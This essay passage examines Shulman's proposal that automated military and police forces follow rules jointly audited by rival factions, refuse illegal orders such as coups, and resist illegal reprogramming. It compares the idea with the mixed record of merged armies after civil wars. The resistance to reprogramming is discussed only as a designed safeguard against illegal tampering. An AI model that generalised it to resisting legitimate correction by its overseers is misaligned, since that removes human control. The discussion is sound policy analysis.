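In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that once machines do most of the work of armies and police, democracy will depend on the machines' loyalties. To make these forces trustworthy, he proposed that rival factions jointly audit the rules the machines follow, and that the rules require approval by a large supermajority. He also said the machines should refuse illegal orders, such as an order to carry out a coup, and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them.

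Shulman was mainly concerned with coups in democracies, but the idea also addresses Walter's problem. Disarmed rebels might be safe if the country's only army could not attack them, and they wouldn't have to trust officers who had recently been their enemies.

Merged human armies are the closest precedent, and their record is discouraging. Nearly 40% of the peace settlements for civil wars between 1945 and 2006 called for some form of merged forces, according to Krebs and Licklider. They studied eleven cases and found that deeper mergers were associated with more durable peace but were rarely the cause of it. The same political conditions that let the rivals merge their armies also kept the peace. Earlier statistical studies often found a link between merging forces and peace, but Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (2017) points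 out that most of them counted agreements to merge, not whether the armies did.

Bosnia's army still had separate units for each nationality. Lebanon's military merger was impressive, but sectarian politics left the army unable to keep the peace inside the country. An automated force could also fail to keep the peace if it needed both factions' approval to act. If it didn't need their approval, its rules would have to specify in advance which orders are illegal. Shulman notes that in some Latin American crises, the president and congress have each claimed to be in the right, and the army has chosen between them.

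When a deal breaks down, soldiers in a merged army can return to their old commanders, while an automated force might keep following the agreed rules. The record of merged armies therefore doesn't show that Shulman's proposal would fail, though it suggests that factions hostile enough to need such a force may be unable to agree on its rules.

Auditing the machines would raise the same problems as inspecting a rival state's AI. Until the auditors finished and the new force was in place, the rebels would be as exposed to attack as the fighters at Zimbabwe's assembly points were, and might still need foreign soldiers to protect them.
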